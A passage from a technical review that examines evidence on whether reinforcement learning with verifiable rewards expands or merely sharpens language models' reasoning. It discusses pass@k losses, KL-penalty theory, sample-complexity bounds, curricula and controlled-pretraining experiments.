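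The way answers were marked may also matter. In their main results, Suqin Yuan and colleagues accept a response if any boxed expression in it is correct. Those results imply that the base model failed about 211 of the same problems, not 265. On some of the supposedly unsolvable problems, the model may therefore have put the right answer in the wrong place. However, 68 of the 265 problems counted as solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which is hard to attribute to one lucky sample. I would not conclude much from the gains in this run alone, but they are enough to show that the average is a poor measure for finding such gains.

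The researchers' explanation for the losses is that most training goes to problems with nothing left to gain at large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small rise in p raises pass@k at the rate

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, the slope of pass@k with respect to p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 256 when p is zero and less than a trillionth when p is one in eight. So once one of eight rollouts has succeeded, further training on that problem may improve first-attempt accuracy but can hardly raise pass@256. It still pushes the model towards the approaches it already favours, which can make it worse at other problems. Suqin Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining. On Minerva and OlympiadBench together, the last 15 of the 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

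They tested the idea by training separate models, each updated only on problems with a particular number of successes among the eight rollouts. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Updating on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

Ordinary GRPO could not have produced that gain, because a group of eight failures gives it no signal. Suqin Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong rollout a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, which would have cancelled it. Each update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and moves probability to everything else, without indicating which alternative is right. But the base model may still be able to solve a problem that it failed in all eight rollouts. Even if it has a 99% chance of solving a problem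 within 256 attempts, it has an 87% chance of failing all eight. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can widen coverage at k = 256, but the base model might have found the new solutions with a few hundred more samples.

A softer version of the method gives the most weight to problems with no successes, some weight to those with one to three, and none to the rest. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it reached 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO, but ten points on that benchmark is only three problems, and each method was trained only once. But its first-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME.

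### Why the curves cross

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to borderline problems, which the base model solves between about once in 500 attempts and once in ten. Many groups of eight rollouts on these problems contain no correct answer and so give GRPO no signal. Updates on other problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied. As a result, the rare correct approach may become too unlikely to show up in the samples before training can reward it.

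In Zhou's simplified model, training ends with the language model always answering correctly on problems that started above some success rate and always answering incorrectly on those that started below it. Suppose one problem starts at 30% and ends up always right, while another starts at 1% and ends up always wrong. At k = 1, training gains 70 points on the first problem and loses one on the second. At k = 256, the base model was already almost certain to solve the first problem, so training gains almost nothing there, but it loses 92 points on the second. Averaged over the two problems, the trained model therefore scores higher at k = 1 and the base model scores higher at k = 256.

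Zhou also reports an experiment on 3,000 problems. After training with GRPO, the model no longer solved about 654 borderline problems that the base model had solved. With a modified version of GRPO, that number was about 91. The modified version applied GRPO only to problems the base model could solve in eight attempts. For the rest, it used a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the modified version had a pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for GRPO.

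I would treat those figures with caution. On both benchmarks, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores of Zhou's base model and first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although Zhou describes a longer run with different settings, so the scores cannot count as an independent replication. Zhou also reports about 201 lost problems across all groups, fewer than the 654 reported for the borderline group alone, and does not explain the difference. The arithmetic of the crossing is still valid, but the size of the effect needs confirming.

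### Where in a solution the narrowing happens

A model that no longer produces a solution may still be able to carry it out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* separates these two abilities using Countdown puzzles, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, because a program can list every valid solution. It groups solutions by their first number and operation, so one group contains all the solutions that begin by multiplying 4 by something. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, first-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 29% between steps 50 and 275. Over the same period, the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

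The researchers took valid solutions and compared the probabilities the model assigned them early and late in training. Tokens up to the first operation had become about 90 times less likely on geometric average, and later tokens only about 1.3 times less likely. They then gave the model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, this raised the share of attempts that completed a solution of the chosen kind from 1.8% to 21%. The step-50 model reached 11% with the same help. The early model had used 28 openings that the late model never tried in 320 attempts. When given these openings, the late model succeeded 53% of the time.

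Pass@k thus depends on what a model tends to try as well as on what it can complete. The hint does provide some help with the solution, since it comes from a program that knows which openings work. The losses also still affect anyone using the model without hints, because 33 problems it solved at step 50 remained unsolved at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts each.

Whether this run shows a loss or a gain depends on the starting point. The researchers measured the losses from step 50 because the base model gave a correctly formatted answer less than 3% of the time. Measured from the base model, pass@256 rose from 23% to 39%, which would look like an expansion of the model's abilities to anyone who didn't check the format.

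The same narrowing appears on ordinary mathematics. Across six benchmarks, an RLVR-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 30% lower entropy in its choice of first calculation than its base model, with almost the same pass@64. When the researchers gave the trained model first calculations that it had dropped but the base model had used, it reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. The first calculation matters less on longer problems because they leave more room for later mistakes. The narrowing does not seem inevitable. OLMo-3, which went through fine-tuning and preference training before RLVR, kept most of its variety of first calculations while its pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%.

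### A benchmark of problems that base models fail

If a benchmark contains only problems that the base model cannot solve, losses cannot cancel out the gains. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built one in *MATH-Beyond*, starting with 53,682 problems from two public collections, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They kept problems with whole-number answers that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model failed in 16 attempts, took a random sample, and checked the stored answers against two stronger OpenAI models. They then drew 1,024 attempts per problem from each of 21 open models. The benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model failed, including 41 that all 11 base models failed. These are not especially hard for people by the benchmark's own ratings, which give a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

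A problem can look unsolvable because the checker rejects correct answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven kinds of error in common checkers. Some read only the first boxed number, so a model that wrote 20 and then corrected itself to 25 got no credit. Others rejected a correct answer if it didn't have "Answer:" in front of it.

Each trained model then got 1,024 attempts at the problems its own base model had failed:

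| Trained model | Method | Problems its base model failed | Share it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 5% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | RLVR | 115 | 8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | RLVR | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RLVR | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 66% |

The two Nemotron models come from the ProRL project, whose long training had produced large gains on logic puzzles, but they solved only 9 and 11 of these 115 mathematics problems. Skywork's training used a higher temperature and actively controlled entropy, which may have helped the model explore. The distilled models show that small models can learn to solve many of these problems, although their training differed in too many ways to compare the methods directly.

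Even the small RLVR gains could be partly noise. If the base model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 36% chance that it will fail all of its first 1,024 attempts. The same model, unchanged, would then have a 64% chance of solving the problem in another 1,024. The percentages in the table include every such success as a gain. The problems also come from collections made for reinforcement learning, so some of the RLVR models may have been trained on them. That makes the low scores more striking, but it also means a high score would not prove that a model could solve new problems.

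### What a fair test would fix

A fair test should draw two separate sets of samples from the base model. The first set identifies the unsolved problems, and the second shows how many of them the base model solves by chance on a fresh try. The trained model's gain is how many more of these problems it solves than the base model did in the second set, given the same number of attempts. Researchers should fix that number in advance and report how many samples were correct for each problem, since five correct samples are much stronger evidence than one.

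Choosing the prompt is harder. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, either the one from RLVR training or the benchmark's default. That keeps the comparison simple, but the training prompt suits the trained model, which was trained to answer in that form. Adding worked examples to the prompt might teach the base model something about the solution as well as the format. A cautious evaluator would try several prompts and count a problem as unsolved only if the base model fails with all of them.

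Temperature raises a similar problem. Yue and colleagues found that the base model did worse above a temperature of 1, while the trained model was much less sensitive to temperature, so they used 0.6 for both. Low temperatures make rare tokens rarer and top-p sampling can remove them, which can hide the rare solutions that a large-k test is meant to find. It would be fairer to choose each model's best setting on a separate set of problems, using the same k as in the final test.

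The test problems should be newer than the base model's training data and absent from the RLVR training set, or the octagon problem will happen again. They should also resemble the training problems closely enough that a failure doesn't just reflect a change of subject, as may have happened on Minerva. When the answer is a short number, someone also has to check the reasoning, though most of this checking is unnecessary for problems graded by unit tests or formal proofs.

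## How training could reach answers the base model almost never gives

In RLVR, a model learns only from responses it has sampled, so a solution with a very low probability may never earn a reward. The theory is clearer than the experimental evidence. The RLVR objective allows a model to move very far from its base model, but the first success can take impractically many attempts. Training can avoid most of these attempts if partial progress is rewarded, so the source of that reward matters a great deal.

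### Solutions with a probability of zero

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that RLVR cannot take a model outside the base model's support, the set of responses to which the base model gives a nonzero probability. The theorem assumes that training starts from the base model and uses only rewards for the current model's own rollouts. The base model never samples a correct response outside its support, so no reward can make that response more likely. The same holds after every update. Even with unlimited attempts, the trained model therefore cannot solve a problem that the base model could never solve.

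This result means very little for real language models, because their support includes every possible text up to the length limit. They turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which uses exponentials that are never zero. Top-p sampling does set some tokens' probabilities to zero, but those zeros need not last, because updates from other rollouts change the same weights and can make a discarded token likely enough to be sampled again.

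Wu and colleagues accept that exact zeros are rare, and also limit how fast a tiny probability can grow. For updates that only make sampled wrong answers less likely, they show that a response of T tokens with an initial probability of ε has, after K updates, a probability of at most

ε × exp(2ηTK)

where η is the step size. They regard this as negligible because ε can be as small as one likes. But for any particular ε, the exponential soon takes over. With a step size of 0.001, a 1,000-token solution and 100 updates, it is about 10 to the power of 87, so the limit rules out nothing.

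### Solutions gained and lost in practice

A more useful measure is empirical support, Wu and colleagues' term for the set of correct answers that a model produces with probability above a small threshold ε. They estimated it by drawing up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and usually 1,024 or 2,048 per problem in other subjects. A model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row very probably has a success rate below one in 2,700 on it. They counted the problems that only the trained model solved (gained) and those that only its base model solved (lost).

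| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

All eight trained models examined lost more problems than they gained. Luck could explain a difference as small as 16 gained against 23 lost, but not 48 against 175. However, these totals include SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, which accounts for 26 of the 163 problems that the first version of ProRL lost. They also leave out the logic puzzles on which ProRL had improved most.

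Wu and colleagues tested those puzzles separately. The base model often wrote its answers in a format the checker rejected, so they clarified the instructions and accepted more formats. This makes it much less likely that ProRL had only taught the model how to present an answer. In one type of puzzle, the model has to colour a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points have the same colour. The base model solved none of these puzzles on the first attempt, 41% within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. The trained model solved 88% on the first attempt. On boxnet, the planning task that the starting model had seemed unable to do, the base model solved 35% of the problems within 16,384 attempts and the trained model solved 49%.

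With 128 attempts per puzzle, the graph puzzle results suggest that training greatly expanded what the model can do, but with 4,096 attempts they suggest mostly sharpening, which means making solutions the base model could already produce more likely. Either way, training made the model reliably produce solutions that had appeared only about once in several thousand attempts, so rarity alone does not prevent training from reaching a solution.

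### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty in many recipes might seem to keep rare solutions rare. If the base model q is the reference, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from q, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives the best possible policy:

π*(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

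Here R is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. (Wu and colleagues derive the same formula but write β for what is 1/β here.) With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β), keeps the probability of every wrong response the same, and then rescales them all.

Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly once in a million attempts, and β is 0.05. The multiplier is exp(20), or about 485 million, which raises the weight of correct answers from one millionth to about 485. The wrong answers together still have a weight of almost 1, so the best policy is correct 485 times out of 486, or about 99.8% of the time. Strengthening the penalty by doubling β to 0.1 reduces the multiplier to about 22,000, and the best policy is then correct only 2.2% of the time. With β at 0.001, even a solution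 with a base probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ would become almost certain.

The formula also implies that no correct response becomes less likely, because Z is never larger than exp(1/β). On every training problem, the best policy would match or beat the base model at every k. With rewards of 0 and 1, this reweighting cannot eliminate rare correct solutions, although Wu and colleagues suggest that it can. The losses in their table must come from ways real training differs from the formula. Real training samples only a few rollouts per problem, and every update also affects other problems.

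So the objective favours the one-in-a-million answer overwhelmingly, and the obstacle is finding it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / q(y | x) over all prompts and responses

If the example has a single correct response, C is just under a million. For a simplified model that learns only its final layer, they prove that in the worst case every algorithm must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of C and exp(maximum reward/β). Here the exponential is 485 million, so the minimum is on the order of a million samples.

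This holds even for algorithms that look for unusual responses. Foster and colleagues show that such algorithms can need far fewer rewards, because they choose which responses to check. That would help a great deal if each check required a laboratory experiment or hours of an expert's time. It helps much less in mathematics with stored answers, where checking takes almost no computation and generating the responses takes most of it.

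### Why learning starts slowly

Even after the first success, a rare solution becomes more likely only slowly. The simplest model of this has one adjustable number, θ, and only two possible outcomes, a correct response with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

The average reward is p itself. Suppose training follows the exact slope of the average reward in very small steps, so that chance plays no part. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so θ changes at the rate

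dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

and p changes at that rate multiplied by the same slope again:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × dθ/dt = p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p appears because a model that rarely succeeds is rarely rewarded. The other appears because a probability near zero hardly moves when the underlying score changes. Integrating from a starting value p₀ gives the time to reach one half:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

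For small p₀, the first term dominates, so the time is roughly 1/p₀. It is about 13 units from a starting probability of 10%, 108 from 1%, 1,013 from 0.1%, and just over a million from one in a million. In the last case, the success rate stays below 1% for 99.99% of that time and then rises suddenly, much as in DELTA.

Unlike this model, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes a larger advantage. With 16 rollouts per group and a very small p, the average update is about 3.9 times larger (the square root of 15). The early phase of training is then about four times faster, but its length still grows as 1/p₀ because groups without a success still contribute nothing.

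A better algorithm cannot always avoid the need to check so many responses. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model with one correct response per problem. It finds that the number of checked responses grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the base model's chance of giving the correct response. It also proves that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from final rewards can do substantially better. If the base model is no better than random guessing on a problem, the number grows exponentially with the length of the answer. An answer of 20 tokens with ten options for each would take about 10²⁰ checks.

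These results describe the worst case, in which practice on one problem may help little with another. In a real network, an update on an easy problem can raise the success rate on a harder one, and many different texts can solve the same problem. The calculations explain why direct practice on a nearly impossible problem fails, but they don't show that the model can't learn to solve it another way.

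### Rewarding one step at a time

Suppose a solution needs two steps, and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the other. If only the complete solution earns a reward, the first success takes about a million attempts. If the first step earns a reward by itself, the model first gets that step right after about 1,000 attempts. Once training has raised the chance of that step to one half, the first complete solution takes about 2,000 more. The slow-start formula gives a similar reduction in training time, from about a million units to about 3,000.

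The number of attempts saved grows quickly with the number of steps. Without intermediate rewards, ten such steps would take 10 to the power of 30 attempts. With them, the model can learn one step at a time, but succeeding at each step half the time is no longer enough. If the first nine steps each work half the time, the model reaches and solves the tenth once in 512,000 attempts. If each of the nine works 99% of the time, it does so about once in 1,100.

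Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a general version of this. If a checker tells the model after every token whether the response so far is correct, the number of checks needed grows with the answer's length multiplied by the number of possible tokens, instead of exponentially with its length. For the 20-token answer, that is on the order of 200 checks. But their checker approves a partial response only if it matches the beginning of the one correct answer. Such a checker effectively supplies the answer, since the model could try tokens one at a time and keep those the checker accepts.

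The two-step example also assumes a lot of outside help. Somebody has to divide the solution into steps, provide a way to check the first step alone, and know that this step leads towards a solution. This is easy for a problem with a known solution. For an open problem in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will be useful, and deciding which results to aim for is a large part of the work.

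The successful experiments had such help. In DELTA, partial credit came from test tapes that the researchers had built. AlphaGo Zero worked without partial credit because its network had learned to judge unfinished positions. A majority vote among a language model's answers can't replace partial credit, because an answer the model almost never gives won't win the vote.

### A ladder of problems

A set of problems can provide the same help without separate rewards for individual steps. If some problems need only the first step, checking the final answer rewards that step. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this works. In its setup, a small transformer gets a starting state and a list of changes to apply in order, and it earns a reward only for the correct final state. It can already apply any single change but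 has to learn which change on the list comes next.

Reinforcement learning succeeds on short lists. When the model trains only on long lists, it does no better than guessing, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with list length. Supervised training on the intermediate states avoids this problem because it corrects every step.

Training on a mix of short and long problems overcomes the barrier, even if they come in no particular order. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a 10-step problem in 35% of attempts and a 20-step problem in 12%, so both provide useful rewards. It would solve a 200-step problem less than once in a billion attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that the model progresses steadily from shorter problems to longer ones if each length in the training set is only a few times the one before. If the gaps are much larger, the model barely improves on the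 next length until it is almost perfect at the current one, and then it improves suddenly.

They found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers. When the training problems increased gradually in length, the models learned short multiplications first and longer ones soon after. When the lengths were widely spaced, accuracy on the harder multiplications stayed near zero for long periods, and on some it never improved.

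ProRL's graph puzzles may be another case. The base model solved 10% of graphs with 15 points on the first attempt but none with 20. ProRL's training data included puzzles from the same collection, so practicing on smaller graphs could have helped the model learn to solve larger ones, which it would rarely have solved by practicing on them alone.

With a ladder of progressively harder problems, a model can learn without a teacher who knows the solutions, but it needs the single-step skill first. The model in this theory already has that skill, which a real language model would have to get from pretraining or an earlier stage of training. Somebody also has to supply problems at every level and a way to check the answers. A program can generate multiplication problems of any length, but nobody has a similar supply of problems leading gradually from competition mathematics to an unsolved conjecture.

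### Small hints from a teacher

When training lacks an intermediate step towards harder problems, a stronger model can supply it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues combined RLVR with a small number of solutions written by a teacher model. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

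Each model went through three rounds of training. In each round, the model first made 256 attempts at every training problem, repeated with three random seeds, to show which problems it could solve and how many attempts it needed. The researchers then chose problems close to the model's limit, including some it solved only after more than 32 attempts and others it didn't solve in 256. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model was trained to imitate the solutions. Finally, the model trained with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit its current level.

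The imitation stage is meant to raise the success rate on the hardest problems enough to give GRPO successes to reinforce. But the model may have failed 256 times without needing a teacher. Cai and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, about one in six groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success.

On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. All five models improved on average, and the sharpening view would not predict such a gain at k = 256.

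The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because the base scores are strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that an older 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 68% on the same competition with single attempts. The test may have cut off long responses or failed to recognise some answers. The teacher's solutions also all ended with a clearly marked answer, so part of the improvement could come from learning to finish in the expected form.

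The comparison with ordinary RLVR is also inconsistent across models. On MATH500, ordinary training reduced the Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%, which suggests that the run went badly. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary training raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks and beat the new method on two of them, without any teacher. The paper's counts of unsolved problems are also hard to use, because it counts 86 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training while its reported percentages imply 53.

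Cai and colleagues compare only the base models, ordinary RLVR and their full method. They did not test training on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, which would have shown how much the imitation contributed. Kim and colleagues had found that a teacher's solutions to problems the student could already solve did not widen its coverage. In Cai and colleagues' study, at least half of the solutions in every round were for problems the student had failed, so the teacher could have added something the student lacked.

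By the standard of practical sampling, the result is probably a real expansion, but it is not self-evolution in the sense of AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own search. Here, another model acted as a teacher and helped exactly where the student was stuck. This help amounted to only 60 to 103 solutions per student over all three rounds, and the student did most of its practice alone. But once a student caught up with its teacher, it would get no more useful hints, and the same loop would stall.

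If correct solutions are only moderately rare, the model could do without the teacher by sampling until the verifier accepts a solution and then imitating it. But if the model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, it may need about three million samples to find one solution to imitate. Without a teacher, it would then need a better way to search, or easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

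## Experiments that control what pretraining contained

If a model pretrained on unknown web text learns to solve a new kind of problem through RLVR, the method may come from the reinforcement learning or from some passage in that text. Sun and colleagues invented a new language for their robot factories, but they could not remove what their model had already learned about finite-state machines. Even searching the pretraining text would only show that it contained a skill. To measure how much the skill depends on pretraining, researchers have to pretrain another model on text that lacks the skill and give both models the same reinforcement learning, which is far too expensive with large models.

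Several groups have therefore pretrained small models on data they chose. *Echo Chamber* did this to trace the format of solutions. Later experiments varied the amount, subject and difficulty of what a model had learned before reinforcement learning.

### Chess models trained on human games

Shen and colleagues built a complete training pipeline for chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The models use no natural language, and their vocabulary has only 81 tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a marker for special cases such as check. The researchers deleted every game that passed through a position used in the later puzzles, so no model could have memorised a puzzle.

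Next, they fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with synthetic reasoning. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed eight first moves and played out several continuations of each. The researchers wrote out these lines in sequence, then gave the best one as the answer, so the reasoning resembles a small search in text. Finally, they applied GRPO to about 62,000 puzzles. A rollout earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched the puzzle's single correct solution.

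They ran this last stage from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and summarised the results in a scaling law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

The score is first-attempt accuracy on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning. The first term, f, is the score when C is 10²⁰, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The fitted form of f is

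f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × exp(−12.85 × L)

By this formula, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the score from 24% to 43% after the same amount of reinforcement learning. More pretraining data also makes reinforcement learning faster. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to g, roughly twice as much as using ten times as many parameters.

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others, with a typical error of about 2 points. The error rose to about 5 points when they left out every run of the largest model size in the fit, so the law is less reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to. The law also cannot hold indefinitely, because it puts no upper limit on the score. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show where their scores would level off. Their estimated ceilings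 ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. So in this experiment, pretraining seems to have largely determined how accurate reinforcement learning could make a model of a given size.

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. SemiAnalysis estimates a higher share, 55%, for post-training at Anthropic and OpenAI, but their budgets are also vastly larger.

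These results are for the first attempt. Pass@16 rose with reinforcement learning in the smallest of the four model sizes tested, but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. Using compute for further pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount for reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern, although 16 attempts are too few to show what a model cannot solve.

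### Which moves became more likely

Chess has few enough legal moves that the researchers could calculate the probability of each one before and after reinforcement learning. They averaged over 128 samples of the model's reasoning per puzzle and found three main effects:

| Effect | Correct move before | Change after training | Puzzles where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a known correct move | Among the top three | Stays there and becomes more likely | Easy |
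| Raising a rare correct move | Outside the top three, below 5% | Enters the top three | Hard |
| Reinforcing a wrong move | Outside the top three | Stays outside, while the model's favourite wrong move becomes more likely | Hard |

The last two effects push pass@16 in opposite directions, which helps explain why it stayed flat. Training made the correct move much easier to find on some hard puzzles but made the model more likely to repeat its mistakes on others.

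A probability below 5% is a weak standard for novelty. These positions have roughly 24 legal moves, so a random choice would give each about 4%. A move with a probability just under 5% has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model rather than the pretrained one. In one hard puzzle that Shen and colleagues describe, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a single wrong move, and fine-tuning spread that probability over many moves before reinforcement learning began.

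A solution that needs several rare moves can still be very rare. If a puzzle needs three correct moves and each has a probability of 4%, the model solves it about once in 15,600 attempts. But the study classifies single positions, so it does not show how often training made such solutions reliable.

The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning had simply sharpened the fine-tuned model's preferences, by raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling. The best-fitting power, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the change. This kind of sharpening keeps the moves in the same order of probability, so it cannot make a rare correct move more likely than a common wrong one. However, sharpening whole responses, as Karan and Du did, can change which first move is most likely, so the result rules out only the simplest version of the sharpening view.

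To test whether the scaling law extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model, mostly on mathematical text. They then applied reinforcement learning to 14 versions of the model, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Versions with more pretraining again reached higher first-attempt accuracy and improved faster.

### Problems at the edge of the model's competence

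*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) controls the difficulty of the training problems more directly. A program generates arithmetic word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and a template sets the subject, such as animals in a zoo or schools in a city. The program also checks every step of a solution and counts a response as correct only if all the intermediate quantities are right. This removes most of the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on AIME.

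They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model solved nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained separate copies of it with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the copy had trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems harder than any in pretraining. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little, as expected, since GRPO needs occasional successes to learn. Training on problems the model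 had already mastered soon stopped helping.

Zhang and colleagues use the model's "edge of competence" to mean the productive range, the problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many. In another experiment, they kept the reinforcement learning the same and changed the share of pretraining problems near the top of the difficulty range. A larger share always gave a better final model. But reinforcement learning added the most when that share was about 20%, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When the share was 50%, the base model was stronger and had less to gain.

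The researchers also tried using part of the compute for mid-training, in which the model continues to predict the next token but on text closer to the later tasks. Mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. With more compute, however, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems. The worked examples may therefore have reduced the compute needed without teaching the model anything it could not eventually have learned through reinforcement learning alone.

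### How much exposure a new subject needs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a model could apply its reasoning to an unfamiliar subject. In pretraining, the model saw zoo problems of every difficulty but only the simplest school problems, those with two operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. The reinforcement learning was the same each time, with half its problems about schools and up to 20 operations.

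When simple school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve harder ones during reinforcement learning. At 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. If the shares refer to tokens, 10 million tokens of simple school problems were too few and 100 million were enough. The model had never seen a long school problem before reinforcement learning, so it must have combined its basic knowledge of the new subject with reasoning learned on the old one.

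Two further experiments show that 1% is not a general threshold, because the exposure a model needs depends on what the pretraining examples teach and how much practice follows. When school problems of every difficulty made up 0.1% of pretraining, transfer was substantial even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When simple school problems made up 1% of pretraining, the model gained little if at most 1% of the reinforcement learning problems were about schools, but its pass@128 rose by more than 76 points when 10% were.

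### Shortcuts that were absent from pretraining

The order of the pretraining examples can matter as well as their number. In the symbol-rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining examples applied only one rule at a time. In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and the hardest strings were too long to reduce within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

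The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into single steps, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", which had never appeared in its pretraining data. This is a much stricter test of novelty than the 5% threshold in the chess study. However, the length limit creates much of the difficulty, and with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems by applying the rules one at a time.

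The researchers then compared two sets of pretraining data with the same proportion of steps that shorten a string. These steps tended to follow one another in the first set and were more scattered in the second. Only models pretrained on the first set readily developed the shortcuts. Reinforcement learning needed examples of a procedure to compress, not just practice with isolated rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, which is about a hundred times larger. They first fine-tuned it to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, using invented names for the gates. The test circuits were too long for that method, with 40 at each of four levels. The fine-tuned model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 at the four levels within 16 attempts. In 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly used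 a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required. The effect is therefore not confined to tiny models. However, Qwen's pretraining data very probably included the same simplifications under their usual names, so it is again uncertain whether reinforcement learning took the model beyond its pretraining.

### When pretraining gets in the way

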